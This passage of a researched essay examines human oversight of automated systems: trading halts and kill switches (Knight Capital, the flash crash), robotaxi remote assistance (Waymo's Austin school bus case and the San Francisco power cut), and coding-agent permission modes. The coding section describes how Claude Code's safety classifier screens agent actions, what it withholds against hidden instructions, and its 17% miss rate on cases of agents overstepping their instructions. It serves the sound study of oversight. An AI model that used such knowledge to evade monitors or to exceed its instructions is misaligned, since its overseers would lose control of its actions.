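Staff could have disconnected the whole router knowing only that the position was growing and that nobody could explain it. But SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have left many customers' orders unfilled. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, staff had to weigh leaving those orders unfilled against a loss whose size and cause they did not know.

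An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have tripped in about one second. Even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the router in under four minutes. A cheaper safeguard, having a second technician check the installation, might have caught the missed server and prevented the failure altogether.

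Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its desks kept quoting prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013), so the account of that morning is the regulator's.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

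Knight's losses began with a mistake at one firm, but in the flash crash, programs at many firms drove prices down together, although most of the programs were working as designed. The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already falling, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program had one instruction, which took no account of price or time:

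contracts to sell now = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

This rule makes sense only if heavy trading means there are many buyers. At first the buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a position only briefly. When these programs began selling what they had bought, much of it went to other high-frequency programs, which soon sold it again. Suppose this reselling raises the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000. The fund's program then sells 2,700 a minute instead of 900, although nobody has become more willing to keep them.

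In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. The fund group had made a sale of similar size before, using manual trading and several programs that considered price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

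At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The exchange had set the safeguard to trip when the next trade would move the price too far. During the pause, traders and their programs could still enter, change and cancel orders. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The fund's program kept selling under the same instruction until about 2:51, while the price rose.

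The timing suggests that the pause broke the cycle, but one episode cannot show what would have happened without it. The report also does not cover every cause. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing orders in the E-Mini market that he meant to cancel, and US authorities held that he had added to the selling pressure on the day of the crash. A committee of supervisors could not have agreed on a halt within those 15 seconds, whatever the causes were.

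Individual shares fared worse, partly because of other automatic stops. Many firms had set their programs to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could assess the risk before trading again. Each pause protected the firm that made it but also removed that firm's offers to buy and sell from the market. Some of the remaining orders met only placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and shares in sound companies traded for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

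The pause in the futures market stopped everyone at once, but when individual firms paused their own trading, the others kept trading without them. Stopping a program is therefore not always safe when other programs depend on it, which also matters for shutting down AI agents.

### Limits, price bands and kill functions

*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that briefly halt trading when prices move too sharply. The SEC approved the first such halts for single stocks in June 2010. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

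These circuit breakers acted only after the price had moved. Starting in 2013, US exchanges replaced them with price bands under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. A program calculates a stock's average price over the past five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below it. The original plan set the distance at 5% for most large companies' shares during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

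The bands apply only during the regular trading day, and overnight trading has grown. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes overnight price bands that vary by trading venue. It advises brokers to review trades outside these bands and trades possibly meant to move them. Anyone who can influence recent prices can manipulate a threshold that a program calculates from them.

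Price bands protect the market as a whole. The SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies before a broker's order reaches an exchange. It requires the broker to have checks that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

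The SEC adopted this rule in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. The firm had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but it had mainly listed them and confirmed that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Its chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that it complied. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule.

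The rule remains in force, and FINRA distinguishes two ways of applying it. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until a member of staff reviews it and decides whether to release it. A soft block is therefore an approval gate for the few orders that look wrong. FINRA advises firms to have staff record their reasons for each release and a supervisor check those reasons separately. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists brokers' unreasonable capital and credit thresholds among FINRA's latest findings.

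A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows why the difference between the two kinds of block matters. British regulators found that a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares had entered an order to sell $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up of warnings about the rest without having to read them all, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in pieces. By the time the trader overrode the program by cancelling the order, it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and prices had fallen sharply in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe.

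In the EU, trading firms must also have a kill function. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues where it trades. In its answer *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

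The regulation also requires the firm to be able to identify the program, trader or client behind every order. Knight lacked this kind of information when unexplained trades piled up in a mixed account. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because SMARS would have sent new ones and the trades already made would have stood. The firm also had to disconnect SMARS from the market.

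The EU also requires a control that fits Knight's fault more closely. A firm must limit how many times a program can repeat the same trading strategy. Once the program reaches the limit, the system switches off automatically until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

After the Citigroup error, European regulators examined how firms apply such controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing is non-binding guidance. A summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, adds that ESMA expects controls on all orders sent to trading venues and considers it best practice to apply the specific requirements to non-algorithmic trading too.

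ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program chose the price, timing or quantity, even if a person then approves it, so a firm does not fall outside the rules by having a trader authorise every order. ESMA also expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. It lists changes to thresholds or to the logic of a kill switch among the reasons to retest a system, because a faulty safeguard can stop trading for no reason or fail to stop it when necessary.

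### Who sets the threshold and who pulls the switch

In most of these controls, people set a threshold in advance and a program acts when it is reached. The controls differ more in how trading resumes.

| Control | Who sets it | What stops the trading | How the stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second futures pause | Exchange | Program | Automatically |
| US price band | Exchanges, with SEC approval | Program | The exchange reopens trading in the stock |
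| Hard block | Broker | Program | The order stays rejected |
| Soft block | Broker | Program | A person may release the order |
| EU limit on repeated trades | Trading firm | Program | A person switches the system back on |
| EU kill function | Trading firm | One decision by the firm | The firm decides when to resume |

If nobody intervenes, trading continues until it reaches a limit, and then the order or the market stops automatically. Most interventions, whether by people or programs, stop trading, but Knight's attempted repair changed what the router did.

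A trading halt or a rejected order ends with the event, but the threshold that triggered it stays in place until someone changes it. Exchanges make such changes openly. For example, a list of filings from the SEC (2026) includes an August amendment to the New York Stock Exchange's rule on trading halts, which took effect immediately. A threshold can also change through neglect. Brokers sometimes raise a customer's credit limit for a day, and the higher limit remains if nobody restores the original. Automatic controls can restore it, which keeps a person's intervention from persisting, and FINRA advises firms to check any such controls.

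### Automatic stopping or automatic steering

These controls are arguably automatic stopping because they give the trading programs no new goal or instruction. After the five-second pause in 2010, the fund's program kept selling as before. A hard block prevents an order without replacing it with another. People choose the limits and can revise them, as with the refund shop's cap.

The argument for calling automatic halts and limits steering rests on their effects. Other programs respond to a halt by changing what they do. A price band determines which prices are possible for the next few minutes, and a program calculates it from figures no person has seen. A limit can also work in only one direction. If a firm has reached its capital limit and software rejects every order that would increase its holdings but accepts those that would reduce them, the software is in effect making the firm sell.

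The prospect of a halt can move a market. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The index hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. By most accounts, investors hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them. The regulator suspended the system that week.

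These effects show that an automatic stop can do as much harm as a bad instruction, but they do not make it steering. Almost any intervention in a market changes what others do, so a definition based on effects would cover every halt, including one that a person orders by hand. A more useful definition depends on what the program decides. A program is steering if it chooses a smaller order, a different venue or a new strategy, but not if it only stops an order or a market at a limit people have set. The one-way capital limit is a borderline case because the software picks no trades but lets the firm trade in only one direction.

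ESMA likewise counts software that automatically adjusts trading behaviour in response to losses or exposure as part of algorithmic trading, because the software helps determine the orders. Firms increasingly use machine learning in such software, and its behaviour can change without anyone rewriting a rule. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can together amount to a material change that nobody has tested. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

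A broker could most easily cross from stopping to steering at the soft block. Staff already record why they release each order, and FINRA wants firms to use reviews of those reasons when they assess their controls. If software used those records to raise the limit for every customer whose orders staff nearly always release, the steering would be automatic, and the next order like Citigroup's might not produce a warning.

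## Robotaxi remote assistance: people who advise but do not steer

Robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel. Like a broker's soft block, they refer a few difficult cases to people, who may be thousands of miles away. But a robotaxi's software determines when to refer a case, and at most companies the person can only advise the software.

### How a car asks for help

The American industry separates remote assistance from remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter from a maker of driverless trucks to Senator Edward Markey, explains the definition that an industry consortium published in 2023. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle's own system alone determines how to act on it safely. A remote driver controls the steering, brakes or accelerator.

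Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes its remote assistance in its letter to Markey. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, sometimes even if its software could confidently continue. Waymo's system passes the request to an available human agent certified for that type of request. The agent might check whether the car is clean, answer a question about the road, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then uses or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. After each request, the agent returns to a general pool to wait for the next one, which can come from any car.

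The exchange takes seconds on average, and the car's software keeps control throughout. Waymo also says the software resolves the vast majority of its queries before a person responds.

Waymo's agents see a car only after it requests help, whereas the supervisor in the refund shop could follow the models' messages and step in whenever something looked odd. If a car makes a mistake with high confidence and does not request help, no agent can notice.

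As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures cover only the signal's travel time, not the much longer time a person takes to look at a scene and answer.

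Waymo's Event Response Team, a senior group in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can also use a tool to prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic. This tool is the closest Waymo comes to remote driving, and the company had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey.

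### Tesla's remote drivers and the Markey investigation

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can change a car's path or destination, restart its systems, and nudge it a short way forward or backward. If all of that fails, they can drive it, but only if it is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access. The software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field worker to reach it. But Tesla's staff, like Waymo's, cannot connect to a car whenever they choose. Internal software assigns them to cars that have requested help.

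The speed limit matters because a remote driver sees the road late and the car receives each command late. Tesla did not disclose its delays, but at Waymo's overseas figure of 250 milliseconds each way, half a second would pass between a child stepping out and a command reaching the car, even if the driver reacted instantly. In that half second, the car would travel about 7 feet at 10 mph and about 22 feet at 30 mph. Waymo says it does not use remote driving because of this sensitivity to delay.

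Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. They replied in February and March, and his staff set out the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to say how often people step in to help their cars.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests would mislead, since its cars resolve most of them alone. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey requested, the share of sessions that ended with a person changing the car's driving plan. Motional came closest to answering, reporting that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about steering around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This drop shows that its cars have improved at one task, but not how often they still need help.

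The investigation also found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of them did not hold a US driving licence. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and there is no federal standard for acceptable delay. Markey's staff treat the longer delays as a serious risk, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that no such threshold exists for remote assistance. If an agent needs five seconds to answer a question, the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines adds only 2% to the response time.

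Their doubt that the cars can reject bad advice is more serious. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore a dangerous suggestion, but a Waymo in Texas had recently acted on a wrong answer.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next.

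An empty Waymo approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then overtook it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

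The preliminary report does not explain the agent's answer. Markey's staff ask whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had given them an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff was not the cause. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The agent may have misread the image, or the image may not have shown the signals clearly.

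### Whether the answer was only advice

By the industry's definition, the agent gave advice. Waymo's word "advice" is accurate about who was driving, because the agent did not touch the controls. The car's software chose when to move and how fast, and it could still have braked for a child.

It is less accurate about what decided the outcome. If the car would have stayed put until someone answered, the agent was at a gate, and the "No" was a necessary cause of the illegal pass in Baum and Laux's sense. If the car would soon have moved anyway, the answer only confirmed a mistake the software was about to make. The preliminary report does not establish which is true.

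The car's ability to reject advice also protects against some errors much better than others. When an agent suggests a path, the software can check it against the sensors and wait for a cyclist to pass. But the car may send the agent a factual question because its own evidence is inconclusive, which leaves the software little basis for rejecting the answer. When the sensor evidence is fairly clear, the software could weigh a surprising "No" against it, but only if the designers have decided how much evidence should outweigh a person's answer.

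Waymo could keep the car stopped after a "Yes" and let it proceed after a "No" only if the sensor data or a second agent confirmed the answer. The car would sometimes wait behind a bus whose lights were off, but that is less harmful than passing children who are crossing the road. A second agent could still make the same mistake as the first if both were looking at the same poor image, much as the Patriot batteries' reports reinforced one another in 2003.

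For these reasons, it seems right to call the agent's input advice when the car has independent grounds to reject it, and permission when it does not. The companies could help outsiders judge which is more common by publishing how often their cars reject agents' input.

### Separating the software fault from the human error

Waymos had been passing school buses in Austin for months before that morning, for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, traces the earlier cases to a software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road for it.

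Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. By December, the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year. One allegedly happened while a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task.

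On 12 January, eight weeks after the update, the car did stop, and it moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. Fixing the calculation about blocking the bus would not have corrected that answer. But software determined that the car would request help and how much it would rely on the reply, so the case may involve both kinds of fault.

The headline of *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, goes further than the evidence. The NTSB reported the remote assistant's wrong answer but has not determined a probable cause, and its investigation remains open. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The NTSB has since begun investigating another case, in which a Waymo passed an Austin school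 bus on 25 March while children were boarding (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened a recall query into the software fix to review whether the completed recall had solved the problem. It had found that most of the reported school bus incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Its stated aims are to judge the fix and find the causes of the later incidents, and its opening summary does not mention remote assistance. The causes could include a flaw in the fix, a separate software fault, wrong answers from agents, or a combination.

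The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply to the query that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging evidence about the cars, though a citation requires someone to record and pursue the offence. The reply does not address the agent's answer in January.

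Under the general policy Waymo described in its letter to Markey, an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before handling live requests again. Retraining may make that agent more careful, but it does not change how a car responds to a wrong answer from another agent.

### The San Francisco power cut

The Austin case involved one car and one agent. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymos had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

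Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop without help, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

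Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that requests from its cars for remote assistance began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions because Waymo had designed them to wait for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began parking the cars or recalling them to their depots.

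Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

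SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed for the city's transport and emergency departments, places the largest number of reported incidents after the service was suspended, between 6 and 8 p.m. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents and thought the true number was higher.

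Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is right in the sense that each car apparently did what Waymo had designed it to do, like most of the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash. But the design also contributed, because waiting for an answer, though a cautious default for one car at one junction, is a poor one when hundreds of cars do it in a city where ambulances need to get through.

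The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some of the stationary robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if each agent handles one car's request without considering the others.

### How long a queue takes to clear

A simple calculation shows how a system that normally answers in seconds can keep cars waiting for minutes. The numbers are illustrative, except for the 70 agents. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds and 500 cars ask at the same moment:

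70 agents × 2 requests a minute = 140 requests a minute

500 requests ÷ 140 a minute ≈ 3.6 minutes

In the first two minutes, the agents answer 280 cars. The other 220 wait longer, which is enough for California's regulator to count each as a stoppage. If only half of the agents hold the right certificate, clearing the queue takes just over seven minutes. Even with all the agents answering, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute if new requests keep arriving at 200 a minute.

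The example assumes that all 70 agents are free to help San Francisco, which understates the wait because they also serve Waymo's other cities. It also assumes that no car resolves its own question while it waits, which overstates the wait. Either way, network delay hardly matters, because cutting it from 250 milliseconds to 150 would save a tenth of a second on a wait of several minutes.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the company analyses demand closely and can add remote assistance when needed. But its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed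 a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operations. California had already passed a law that requires companies, from July 2026, to staff a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

A company can shorten the queue by adding staff, running fewer cars, or having each car request help less often. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Waymo has focused on reducing requests. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there have that context and send fewer requests.

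Such a mark changes how every car in the region behaves for as long as it is in place, whereas an agent's reply moves one car through one junction. If a staff member sets it, that person is steering the fleet, far more efficiently than by answering hundreds of identical questions. Staff also have to remember to remove the mark when the power returns, or cars will keep treating the area as a special case.

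### Who can intervene, and when

What happens if nobody answers depends on why the car asked, so remote assistance does not have a single default.

| Situation | What a Waymo does without an answer |
|---|---|
| The software can settle its own question | Drives on |
| It is waiting for confirmation at a dark signal | Stays where it is |
| It has lost its connection to remote assistance | Looks for a safe place to pull over |

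The car can proceed without the agent's response in the first situation but must wait for it in the second. Waymo's general description of remote assistance fits the first, which is probably far more common, but the trouble in San Francisco came from the second.

Remote agents mostly supply a fact, approve a manoeuvre or suggest a path to the car, without stopping it or changing its destination. Sometimes their advice is closer to an instruction. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the stopped car to move to the kerb. Tesla's staff sometimes go further and drive a car themselves.

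A remote assistant's reply normally applies only to the manoeuvre it was meant for, but it can also affect later driving. Motional told Markey that path plans reviewed by its staff can become training data, so that its cars need less help in future. A person's suggestion for getting around one blocked pick-up area may then influence how the whole fleet drives. This breaks the ban on standing rules under the stricter reading of human override without automated steering, while under the looser reading, whether it does so depends on whether engineers choose which plans the fleet should learn from or the training process absorbs them automatically.

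A person gives the advice, but software determines when to request it, who receives the request and whether to follow the answer, which gives the software unusual influence over its own oversight. Waymo's changes after the power cut make another backlog less likely, but agents will not see the situations for which cars no longer request help. Nobody watches the cars between requests, so if the software wrongly classifies a bus's signals as off, with enough confidence that it sends no request, the car will drive past before anyone can correct the error.

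## Coding agents: from approving each action to interrupting

A robotaxi contacts a person only when its software needs guidance. Coding agents, by contrast, at first asked permission before almost every step. They are AI models that write and repair software by editing files and running shell commands, which are typed instructions that copy, delete, install or send things. One wrong command can wipe a database or publish a password, so requiring human approval seemed a sensible precaution. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI introduced second models that could handle most approvals, and Anthropic published figures on how well people had been handling them.

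### Three ways to run Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes, including Manual, bypassPermissions and auto. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, the agent waits for the user's answer before most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network. In bypassPermissions mode, it acts without asking, with a few exceptions such as deleting the user's home directory, and Anthropic recommends this mode only on isolated machines. In auto mode, a classifier passes or blocks actions in the user's place, and the user can still interrupt.

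| Mode | Who decides on a shell command | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user | The agent waits |
| Auto | The classifier, unless one of the user's rules settles it | The agent carries on, without the blocked actions |
| bypassPermissions | Almost always nobody | The agent carries on |

Many actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. The user's rules apply first. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder are then approved automatically, except for protected files such as settings. The classifier checks the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests.

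Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the agent's actions. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check, which reasons step by step, then reviews whatever the first flagged, reducing false alarms to 0.4%. But the second check also releases some actions that the first rightly stopped. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%.

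The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might have hidden instructions there. Without this information, the classifier cannot verify some facts. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

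When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and continues working. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide whether to approve the action. Auto mode resumes once the user approves it. Users cannot change these thresholds.

When a developer runs the agent unattended from a script, nobody is there to answer. In March, Anthropic ended such runs when they reached a threshold. According to its current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action, so the least supervised runs no longer end automatically at that threshold.

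Auto mode started as an option. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported its release in March for Team plans, where an administrator had to allow it first. Until then, Claude Code had by default required approval for each file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August. Later versions extended this default to every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use the configuration for American health-data law. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

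Users who had already chosen another default kept it. For everyone else, the agent used to wait when the user didn't respond, and now it continues. In Baum and Laux's terms, Anthropic moved these users from in the loop to on the loop without their having to do anything.

### What experienced users did before the change

Many users had already moved from approving each action to interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's prompt and the agent's next stop.

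Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. That fits both trends, but the study cannot distinguish it from other explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting that turns it off. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They were also unusually heavy users, since the comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day.

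Even these users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average. If that held for the experienced group, 100 turns would contain about 1,000 actions and nine interruptions, or about one for every 110 actions.

The February study also used Claude to classify the reasons for interrupting in 500,000 cases. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the reasons were mostly about steering the work towards a better result. The later study found a similar division of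 labour, with people making about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it.

Interruption suits that kind of steering because the user has time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks after ten minutes can still redirect a task that is going wrong. But a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it. Under the time condition in the first section, interruption can therefore replace approval for slow mistakes, but fast mistakes have to be stopped some other way.

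Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and Anthropic called such pauses an important kind of oversight. But auto mode nudges Claude to keep going without clarifying questions unless the user's prompt relies on them, so a user who switches to it gets fewer permission prompts and probably fewer questions.

### Approval fatigue and the 1,053 testers

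Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figure, and 97% according to its August figure. These rates alone don't show that people had stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless.

In August Anthropic reported that 62% of users had run the agent with its checks off or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports of problems with how agents handled files and found 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically. Some faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

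Awareness of the risks does not seem to make developers much more careful when they approve an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, most respondents were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but worry was not associated with more careful approval. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more careless approval than the others for six of seven types of action. These answers are self-reported, and respondents have more reason to understate carelessness than to exaggerate it.

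To measure the habit directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

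The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the person alone stopped 6, which implies that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
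| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company required both to agree before a command could run:

classifier alone: 937 ÷ 1,053 = 89.0%

classifier and person: (937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

The person adds about half a percentage point, less than the 13.6% would suggest. If testers had caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, they would have stopped about 16 instead of 6. The most likely explanation is that these commands were less obvious, and so harder for people to catch as well. A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes, but the testers also missed most of the commands the classifier missed.

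Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain that decline, but even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them good at catching dangerous commands.

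### How far the comparison can be trusted

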